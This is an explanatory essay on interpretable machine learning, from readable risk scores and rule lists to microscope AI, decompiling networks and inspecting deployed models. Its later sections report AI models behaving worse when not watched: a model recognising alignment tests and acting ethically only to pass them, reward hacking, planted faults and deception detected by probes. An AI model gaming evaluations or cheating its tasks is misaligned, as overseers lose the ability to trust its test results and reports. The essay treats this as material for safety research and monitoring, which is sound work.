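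The plain version can't represent interactions between variables, such as a disease that is more dangerous in the young than in the old. Developers therefore often add terms for pairs of variables, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can view as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular method for fitting these models, builds each curve from many small corrections, cycling through the variables.

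### The asthma patients

The invented patient is based on a real case. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. One of the other methods produced readable rules, and on one dataset it learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

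The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it might have sent those patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have rated them as safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

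Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model had a curve for each of 46 input variables, plus terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma pattern was visible, and people could delete or redraw its term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks in the 1990s, believes they had learned the chest-pain pattern too.

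Caruana and colleagues also predicted which of about 300,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
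| Random forest (many decision trees, opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model did best on pneumonia and practically tied on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

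The readmission model also shows how quickly models become hard to read as they grow. It had 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine all of it and instead looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most. A doctor can check one prediction that way, but a fault affecting a rare kind of patient could stay hidden among the other terms.

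#### What editing can and can't fix

People can't tell whether a curve is wrong for their purpose just by reading it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and patients with asthma do die less often under it. The same curve is dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide how to treat patients.

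The curves aren't causal either. If developers remove a variable and retrain the model, the curves for correlated variables change to include some of its effect. A hospital that dropped asthma from the data and retrained might find part of the asthma effect in the curve for chronic lung disease.

A much larger study measured this problem for sex. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM on answers to an American health survey to identify people who had already had a heart attack. At one screening threshold, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had one but only 75.4% of the women. Averaged over several runs, the gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers partly stand in for sex. Also adjusting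 the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point.

Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked on XGBoost, an opaque model made of boosted trees, so closing the gap did not require a readable model. The EBM did make it easier to see where the gap came from, by showing that sex interacted with age, general health and smoking.

### Three rules for predicting reoffending

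An even simpler kind of model is a rule list, which people read from the top until a rule applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built lists that predict whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years. A typical one is:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict yes.
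3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Lists like this were right 66.5% of the time on people the algorithm hadn't seen, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between test groups. Angelino and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the lists and other standard methods, including random forests.

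The list looks like something a clerk might write in five minutes, but finding the best one is a hard computing problem. The algorithm, called CORELS, minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.005, each extra rule must reduce the error on the training data by at least half a percentage point. There were about 122 candidate conditions, which give almost 1.8 million ordered choices of three. CORELS avoids checking them all by calculating, for a partial list, the lowest score that any longer list starting the same way could reach. If that score is worse than the best found so far, it discards all those longer lists. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that no better list exists for that training data and those conditions.

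The comparison makes COMPAS look bad, but both methods are wrong about a third of the time. Both also wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, by similar margins. The rule list at least let Angelino and colleagues suggest a reason, which is that the black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences on average (4.4 against 2.6). People can then argue about whether a court should use those facts, though the list doesn't settle the question.

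Even with a four-line model, readers can mistake irrelevant conditions for reasons behind a prediction. Someone aged 30 with five prior offences reaches the third rule, so a reader might explain the prediction by saying that the person isn't a man of 18–20, isn't 21–22 with 2–3 priors, and has more than 3 priors. But everyone with more than 3 priors gets a "yes", whichever rule applies, so the first two parts are irrelevant. *No silver bullet* makes the general objection that explanations read off trees and rule lists can contain any amount of unnecessary material. A program can quickly calculate the shorter explanation, so this is a smaller problem than a false explanation.

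### What readability costs on tables

Since 2025, evidence has accumulated on both sides. The heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which compared ten kinds of model on 442,067 people, is among the best evidence for Rudin's view. The EBM scored an AUC of 0.8430, the best opaque model 0.8440, and even logistic regression scored 0.8405. The choice of input variables affected the scores far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had often reported about 0.89, and every model in this study also reached that figure when the data included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often follow a heart attack. Removing those two variables lowered each model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

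Large benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, compares methods on many datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. A carefully tuned EBM was rated 1292, against 1446 for XGBoost and 1532 for LightGBM, another system of boosted trees. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 240 points means that LightGBM should do better on about 80% of datasets. The benchmark also estimates that switching to the best method for each dataset would reduce error by an average of 14.4% for EBM users and 8.3% for LightGBM users, so readability made predictions noticeably worse, though not hugely so.

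Opaque models have since improved a great deal. The newest are tabular foundation models, large networks usually trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. They take the labelled rows of a new table as input and predict the missing answers without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 2103 for its model and 1402 for a tuned XGBoost. The EBM was already behind XGBoost in 2025, so it is presumably far behind the leaders now.

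These results conflict less than they seem to, because an Elo rating mostly reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. In the heart-attack study, the best opaque model beat the EBM by 0.001, which would count as a win. Benchmarks also include tables with much less noise than data on human illness or crime, and Rudin's theory predicts that complicated models will do better on the less noisy tables.

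The theory looks less secure for loan default, a noisy problem with high stakes. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". But *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, an earlier model in the same family, beat CatBoost, the best conventional method, on 13 of 14 default datasets. CatBoost is itself opaque. The gains may be small, but they are too consistent to fit Rudin's claim that complex neural networks can't help with such problems.

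Readable models are also improving. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model on 300 datasets and found that it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They also made 40 harder tests by removing regions of the training data and measuring how well the models predicted there. The additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, probably because its smooth curves give reasonable predictions across gaps in the data. This is useful for safety because real patients and borrowers often differ from those in the training data.

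However, the model of Dimitriadis and colleagues gains some of that accuracy by including every pair of input variables, which makes it harder to read. With a 46-column table like the pneumonia data, a doctor would have 1,035 heat maps to read, whereas Caruana and colleagues used 10. *XNNTab* (2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tables readable. It beat the standard readable models on nearly all of its datasets but was slightly behind XGBoost on several.

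Rudin is right that people shouldn't assume a readable model will be less accurate, but calling the trade-off a "myth" is too strong. For predictions about illness and crime, the loss in accuracy is often close to zero. For tabular data in general, there is usually some loss, and it has probably grown since 2025 because opaque models have improved so fast.

### Images and text

Additive models and rule lists are readable only when each input column means something to people. In a photograph the columns are pixels, and nobody could learn anything useful from a curve for the brightness of pixel 40,217. Rudin accepts that complicated networks dominate vision and language. To make a vision network readable, developers have to add a step that people understand between the pixels and the answer.

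Rudin's example is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images, called prototypes. Given a picture of a bird, it might match the head to one prototype and the throat to another. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each species. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. People can check the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities, and people can't read that computation. If the network matches two heads because both photographs have a green background, the comparison may still look reasonable.

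Concept bottleneck models, like the one for knee X-rays described earlier, use words where Rudin's network uses pictures. They have two stages:

concepts = g(image), answer = h(concepts).

The first stage, g, is normally a deep network, while the second, h, can be a short formula. Suppose an invented model computes

arthritis grade = 0.5 + 2 × bone spurs + 1.5 × joint narrowing.

If g gives 0.8 for spurs and 0.6 for narrowing, the grade is 3.0. A doctor who sees no narrowing can change the 0.6 to 0, which lowers the grade to 2.1. The doctor can correct the concept scores and the formula, but can't see how g got the spur score from the pixels.

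These models often lose accuracy because their concepts don't capture every difference that matters. A model with three yes-or-no concepts can describe an X-ray in only eight ways, so it can give at most eight different answers. If two knees have the same description but different grades, the model must get at least one of them wrong. More concepts help, but someone has to label them in the training data.

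Developers can recover some of the lost accuracy by passing on scores instead of yes or no, but the scores can then carry extra information. The network might learn to give 0.81 for spurs in one kind of patient and 0.84 in another, and h could use the difference to improve its answer. To the doctor, both numbers mean that there are probably spurs. The model is more accurate and looks just as readable, but part of its reasoning no longer passes through the concepts. Accuracy figures for concept bottleneck models are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also checked for such leaks.

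Text makes the list of concepts much longer. A model that sorts customer complaints would probably need only a few dozen, such as whether the writer wants a refund. A model that can continue any text would need names for almost everything people write about, along with grammar, tone and arithmetic. Weight-sparse language models don't need a list of concepts, but researchers have to work out what the remaining connections do. A rule list can replace a risk score but not a chatbot, so the case for models that people can read in full is mostly a case for narrow systems.

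### Who should have to justify the choice

Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. Companies have little reason to follow such a rule voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for each use of a three-line rule list and readable models take more expert time to build. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable alternative is. This version fits the recent evidence better, since the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between tasks that someone has to measure it each time.

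A measured difference would not always favour the readable model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This is a strong objection if the outcomes really are better, but higher accuracy on past records doesn't guarantee better outcomes. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma did survive more often, so a model that used this pattern would score higher on those records than one a doctor had corrected, but it would also send those patients home. Readable models give doctors a chance to notice this before anyone is harmed, though experiments have to test whether people who can read a model actually notice its mistakes.

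## The case for learning from a model instead of deploying it

Rule lists and additive models work on tables with meaningful columns. For chess positions, DNA sequences or ordinary text, the strongest models are large neural networks that nobody can read line by line. Supporters of microscope AI accept this because they want people to study the network and use what it has learned, rather than deploy it.

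*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) sets out the idea. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote it after long discussions with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Their example is Google Translate. People normally use it as a tool, typing in a sentence and getting a translation. A microscope version would give them access to everything the network has implicitly learned about language. A linguist might find out how it distinguishes polite from familiar forms of address, for example, and could still use that finding with the network switched off.

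### Why an unused model might be safer

The safety argument is mostly about manipulation. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wrote in reply to Hubinger that the important feature of microscope AI is that the model doesn't predict how its outputs will affect the people who see them. An agent has to predict the effects of its actions, as even a robot vacuum cleaner does when it moves. An adviser may also learn to predict its effect on people if its training rewards answers that change what they believe or do. With a microscope, people build the tools for reading the model separately, after training. Training didn't reward the model for what those tools would show, so it had no reason to learn to mislead anyone through them. Scientist AI removes the rewards for influencing people, but unlike a microscope, it still answers questions.

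This argument assumes that training is safe. Olah believed that agents trained by trial and error can go wrong in many more ways than models trained to predict data, and Hubinger agreed that prediction seems much safer. Byrnes wasn't sure that any safe procedure exists. He had half-joked about training the model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging the computer out to inspect it. Even then, he thought, a hostile system might leave booby traps on its hard drive. Another commenter suggested training on an abstract game so that the model would learn nothing about people, but such a model would also learn nothing about the causes of Alzheimer's disease.

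The argument also assumes that people won't turn the finished model into an agent, which is as easy to do with a strong predictor as with Karnofsky's tools. And the knowledge itself may be dangerous. People who study a model of viruses could learn how to make a virus spread faster, even if the model never manipulates anybody.

People who learn from a model instead of deploying it also give up a lot of capability. A microscope AI can't write software overnight or answer a customer, and Olah thought microscope AI probably couldn't compete with agents. He had more hope for using interpretability to audit models before release. Hubinger added that a group with a large lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscope AI for quite some time.

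There was also little sign that the method worked. In a later review of Hubinger's post, the researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had learned a great deal from the moves and win probabilities of superhuman programs but, as far as he knew, nothing new about Go from the programs' internals.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best test so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who have all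 held a world championship title.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, much like the pattern for "cat" in the three-neuron network described earlier. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had also considered. They then searched for a list of numbers v, one per neuron, that would

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

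Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the worse line. The dot is the same multiplying and adding that scored the cat pattern. If a three-neuron layer had activations (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 1) in the worse line, the concept (1, 0, 0) would score 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so it would meet the condition. A list of zeros also meets the condition as written, so the search has to exclude it. Minimising the sum keeps most entries at zero, which makes the concept simpler. Schut and colleagues added more comparisons by letting the worse line branch off at later moves, and they reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something.

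The researchers concentrated on two late layers, because AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of activations there than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, activations from the human games spanned 7,857 independent directions, and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. The board positions were about equally varied (730 against 728), so the difference probably didn't come from AlphaZero reaching stranger positions. To find difficult ideas, the researchers also used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

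This search produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability.* For each concept they collected example positions, called prototypes. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
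- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns of activation in human games, and separately from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, however many patterns they allowed. This removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase they looked for the best continuation without help. In the second they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and in the third they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

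| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving nearly half. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but lost if it hasn't. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

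It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The student network had a control, but the grandmasters didn't, since none of them practised on AlphaZero positions unrelated to their concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who already do so routinely. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Each concept's score can only change by whole puzzles, so a total gain of 11 puzzles with this split implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say.

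The study also only partly answers Filan's complaint. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show, but the grandmasters learned by studying its moves, as Go players had done. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, and they admit it isn't clear what the example positions have in common in AlphaZero's internal representation.

### From chess to medicine

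New knowledge would be far more valuable in medicine. The interpretability company Goodfire and its partner Prima Mente have used the approach to look for biomarkers, or measurable signs, that could help doctors detect Alzheimer's disease.

A biomarker that researchers read out of a model is at first a hypothesis. The model's accuracy can't confirm it, because the model may be using an accident of the data, such as how one clinic stored its blood samples. Even a real pattern can be dangerous to act on, as with asthma in the pneumonia models. Researchers therefore have to measure the biomarker directly in patients whose data did not train the model, preferably at other clinics. Even if it predicts the disease there, they need further experiments to find out whether it is a cause, an effect or neither. Once it passes those tests, doctors can use it without the network, and its reliability no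 longer depends on whether anyone understood the network correctly.

### Translating the network into a program

Olah's goal was more ambitious than finding individual concepts. According to Hubinger, he imagined a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a whole network into code people could understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether anyone could do this for a toy network first.

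Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built an automatic method for small networks, called MIPS. People can then run the resulting program and throw the network away. The networks were recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers (the hidden state) that serves as their memory. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that does the task perfectly.
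2. It rewrites the network's weights in a simpler form, ideally without changing its behaviour.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the network's updates, and writes them as a Python program.

The third step depends on hidden states falling into a regular pattern. Suppose a neuron only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can replace the decimals with those whole numbers, which turns the network's arithmetic into integer arithmetic.

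In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits, one for the output and one for the carry. The program it extracted says that

output = carry XOR first digit XOR second digit,
new carry = 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1, and otherwise 0.

The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The program does addition with carrying, as taught in school, but in binary. Michaud and colleagues then formally proved that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones too long for anyone to have tested. They guided the proof by hand and hope to automate that work.

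MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. This comparison is now very old. Michaud and colleagues also kept only the tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and MIPS still failed on about half of them. It couldn't extract programs for finding the smallest number seen so far or for recognising a palindrome. Some networks were too noisy for the clusters to be exact, and others stored information in continuous values instead of separate states.

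A program isn't necessarily easy to read, either. MIPS produced a clear program for adding up the last five numbers in a list. The program stores five values and sums them. Without the simplification step, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, which gives the right answers but which most readers wouldn't understand.

#### What has followed

Later researchers turned to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a transformer designed to be easy to translate into code. One kind of component can only copy a number from elsewhere in the input, and another can only do simple arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. Training gradually forces a definite selection of which numbers to use. The method does about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share, and it handles continuous values, which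 MIPS could not.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated more ordinary small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The translation can be exact if the transformer meets one technical condition, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore deleted the parts that made little difference and replaced others with simple operations, accepting the result if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short programs for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on. It failed for networks that couldn't, perhaps because they had never learned a general method.

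Rudin's objection to imitations applies to a program that matches the network only 90% of the time, but it matters much less if people discard the network and use the program instead. The program then no longer has to match the network, and people can test it or prove things about it directly.

Researchers can also replace only part of a network. *SymTorch* (2026) presents a tool that records a chosen component's inputs and outputs, fits an equation to each output, and replaces the component with the equations, leaving the rest of the network opaque.

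AI systems have also started to do the translation. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave AI agents the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout and asked them to write equivalent Python code without running the network or simulating the game. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote code that matched the network in every game state, although it couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself. However, the network hadn't been trained. Another AI had designed a strategy and written it into the weights, setting only 4% of them. Ordinary training set nearly all the weights of another Breakout network, which would presumably be much harder to translate.

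### When the network is too big to understand

The main objection to microscope AI is that a useful network will always contain more than people understand about it. If people could understand everything in it, the objection goes, they could have written a program instead. The part they understand will therefore always be weaker than the whole network, and somebody will be tempted to deploy the network itself.

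Olah answered that size alone doesn't make a model impossible to understand. No programmer knows all of Linux, but people can understand any part of it they need to. He also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, because weaker models lack the capacity to represent concepts properly and rely on muddled ones. Beyond roughly human level, though, he expected the concepts to be clear but unfamiliar, and increasingly hard for people to learn.

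Evidence from chess gives some support to the second half of that prediction. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in its deeper layers. People may still be able to learn what the deeper layers contain, since Schut and colleagues also looked in late layers and found concepts that grandmasters apparently could learn, although the researchers had rejected nearly all of their candidates before any grandmaster saw them.

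People don't have to understand the whole network if they use only the part they do understand. A model might detect a disease from a thousand signals, most of them weak. If researchers can identify one that is strong enough to use in a blood test, they don't need to understand the other 999. This approach works much better for science, where a short law can often explain a lot of data, than for skills. Grandmasters can learn a few of AlphaZero's ideas, but they won't play like AlphaZero, because much of its strength lies in a huge number of small judgements that don't reduce to a few principles.

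For skills, a program called a model checker could check the network instead. It would work through the entire network, including the parts no person could follow, and try to prove that it has a certain property. For example, it might prove that a drone's controller never orders a descent below 50 metres. People would only have to understand the checker, which can be much smaller than the network. It isn't clear that this is feasible for large networks, and the property has to be precise, as with Aguirre's proofs. People also learn nothing from the proof about how to fly a drone. The proof gives them a reason to deploy the network, and microscope AI was meant to avoid deployment.

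#### Letting the model teach

A model could also teach people what it has learned through conversation, as *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The model would estimate what a person already understands, offer explanations the person hadn't asked for, and adjust them as it went. In one of the paper's examples, a chess tutor detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. The tutor introduces a new word for a superhuman concept, then designs puzzles that build up to that concept. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had no such help and couldn't ask why their own move was worse.

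Learning from a model through conversation gives up part of the original safety argument. A good teacher chooses words for their effect on the student, which a model used as a microscope was never supposed to do. A model that can tell what someone misunderstands can also tell what would mislead them. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviours, and that researchers who suspect deception may do better to inspect the model's internals. They suggest combining the two by asking the model to explain itself while researchers switch off or amplify parts of it. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

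Such teaching is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change what the model says next. People can still check some of what they learn without trusting the model. They can test a chess idea against another program, or a proposed biomarker on new patients. But there is no comparable outside test for a model's explanation of its own intentions, so researchers have to go back to examining the network's internals.

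## The case for keeping general models and inspecting them

Developers can also examine a model's internals while people go on using it. Supporters of this approach don't want to keep strong models out of use, as microscope AI would, or to replace them with narrow tools.

Their first argument against limits is that people would have no realistic alternative to a general model for much of what they now ask AI to do. One general model can explain a tenancy agreement, repair a spreadsheet and draft a letter in another language. Narrow tools take much more work to set up, and nobody will build one for a task that only a few people need done.

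Refusing to build general models may also achieve little if others build them anyway. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argues that the forces behind AI progress are too powerful to stop, but that people can still influence what gets built first and how it is used. He expects any slowdown to be practically impossible if the United States and China reach very powerful AI at the same time. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells general models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also applies more to developers than to users, since a hospital that prefers a readable risk score can use one whatever AI companies build.

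Better inspection might widen the use of general models. In some places the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which rules out a model nobody understands. If inspection could explain a general model's decisions well enough, lenders could use it for this work, which they could not do if AI were limited to narrow tools.

### What an inspection should catch

Amodei argues that most worries about AI arise because developers can't see why a model does what it does. He wants a checkup, like a brain scan, that would very probably find a model's tendency to lie or seek power and the weaknesses that let users trick it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix any problems they found, and scan it again.

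Ordinary testing can't do all of this. Amodei says that questioning a model to detect deception is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. Barez and colleagues add that two models can give identical answers for different reasons, and only one of them may keep working in new conditions. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because a different prompt might have brought the ability out.

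In an early trial at Anthropic, some researchers deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. It isn't clear how many would have succeeded without the tools.

In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was more cautious, predicting that a reliable scan for very advanced AI would probably arrive within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. His plan therefore included a temporary limit as well as inspection. He wanted democracies to gain a lead of a year or two through export controls on chips, and perhaps to use part of it to let interpretability catch up.

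### Tracing a computation through features

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Some want to reverse engineer all of it, which is called ambitious interpretability, while others practice pragmatic interpretability, trying to solve one safety problem at a time with as much understanding as each problem requires.

The ambitious programme needs a list of a model's features. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

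Researchers then trace how the features affect each other. Suppose someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It may have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it may have worked out the state first. To find out which, researchers can:

1. List the features that are active on this prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital".
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them.
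3. Keep the large contributions and draw them as a graph.
4. Switch off a feature in the graph and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

With invented numbers, "Dallas" might have an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "Texas", which gives "Texas" an activation of 2. If "Texas" has a connection of 1.5 to "Austin", it contributes 3. "Capital" contributes another 3, for a total of 6, and the model answers "Austin" if the total is above 5. Switching off "Texas" lowers the total to 3, so the model no longer answers "Austin", whereas a model that had simply memorised the pair would still give that answer.

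Anthropic's researchers found that Claude does take the Texas step, and that it plans rhymes ahead when it writes poetry. These are real explanations, but the researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. Barez and colleagues point out that most tracing methods explain a single token (a word or part of a word), while an agent may produce many thousands of tokens before it does any harm. When researchers switch off part of a network, the rest can also compensate, so a part that normally matters may look unimportant.

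### One safety problem at a time

Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue full reverse engineering, but its progress disappointed them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why they changed course. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the autoencoders could reproduce a model's activations using few features. The team learned little from better scores about whether the autoencoders were useful, and learned more from trying them on practical tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still think autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

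The team now starts from a concrete task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour on the usual alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. The best method needed only two contrasting prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't. The difference between the activations they produce gives a direction,

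v = activations on the test-like prompt − activations on the other prompt,

and the researchers subtracted a multiple of it:

new activations = old activations − α × v.

This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers understood very little of Sonnet's internal workings, but they no longer had to rely on a test that had stopped working.

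The 8% figure is better as evidence that the 0% was wrong than as an estimate of the true rate. Steering can have side effects, which Google DeepMind notes are hard to rule out. Steering along several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more, so the result depends partly on which direction researchers choose.

#### Detectors

A detector, usually called a probe, reads activations without changing them, which makes it suitable for monitoring a model in use. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a logistic regression, the method that earlier researchers applied to pneumonia patients:

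P(dishonest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)).

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a baseline. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds very little computation.

The classifier that detected the trigger in the model with hidden vulnerabilities was a probe of this kind, and Barez and colleagues report that its AUC was above 0.99. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers behaviour that nobody planted. It describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. Goodfire's researchers trained probes to detect the signal in real time.

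Even an excellent probe raises many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and cheats in 100 of them. A probe that catches 99% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest actions will catch 99 cases but flag 9,999 honest actions, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, though it would miss more cheating, or it could send the flagged actions to a slower and more careful check.

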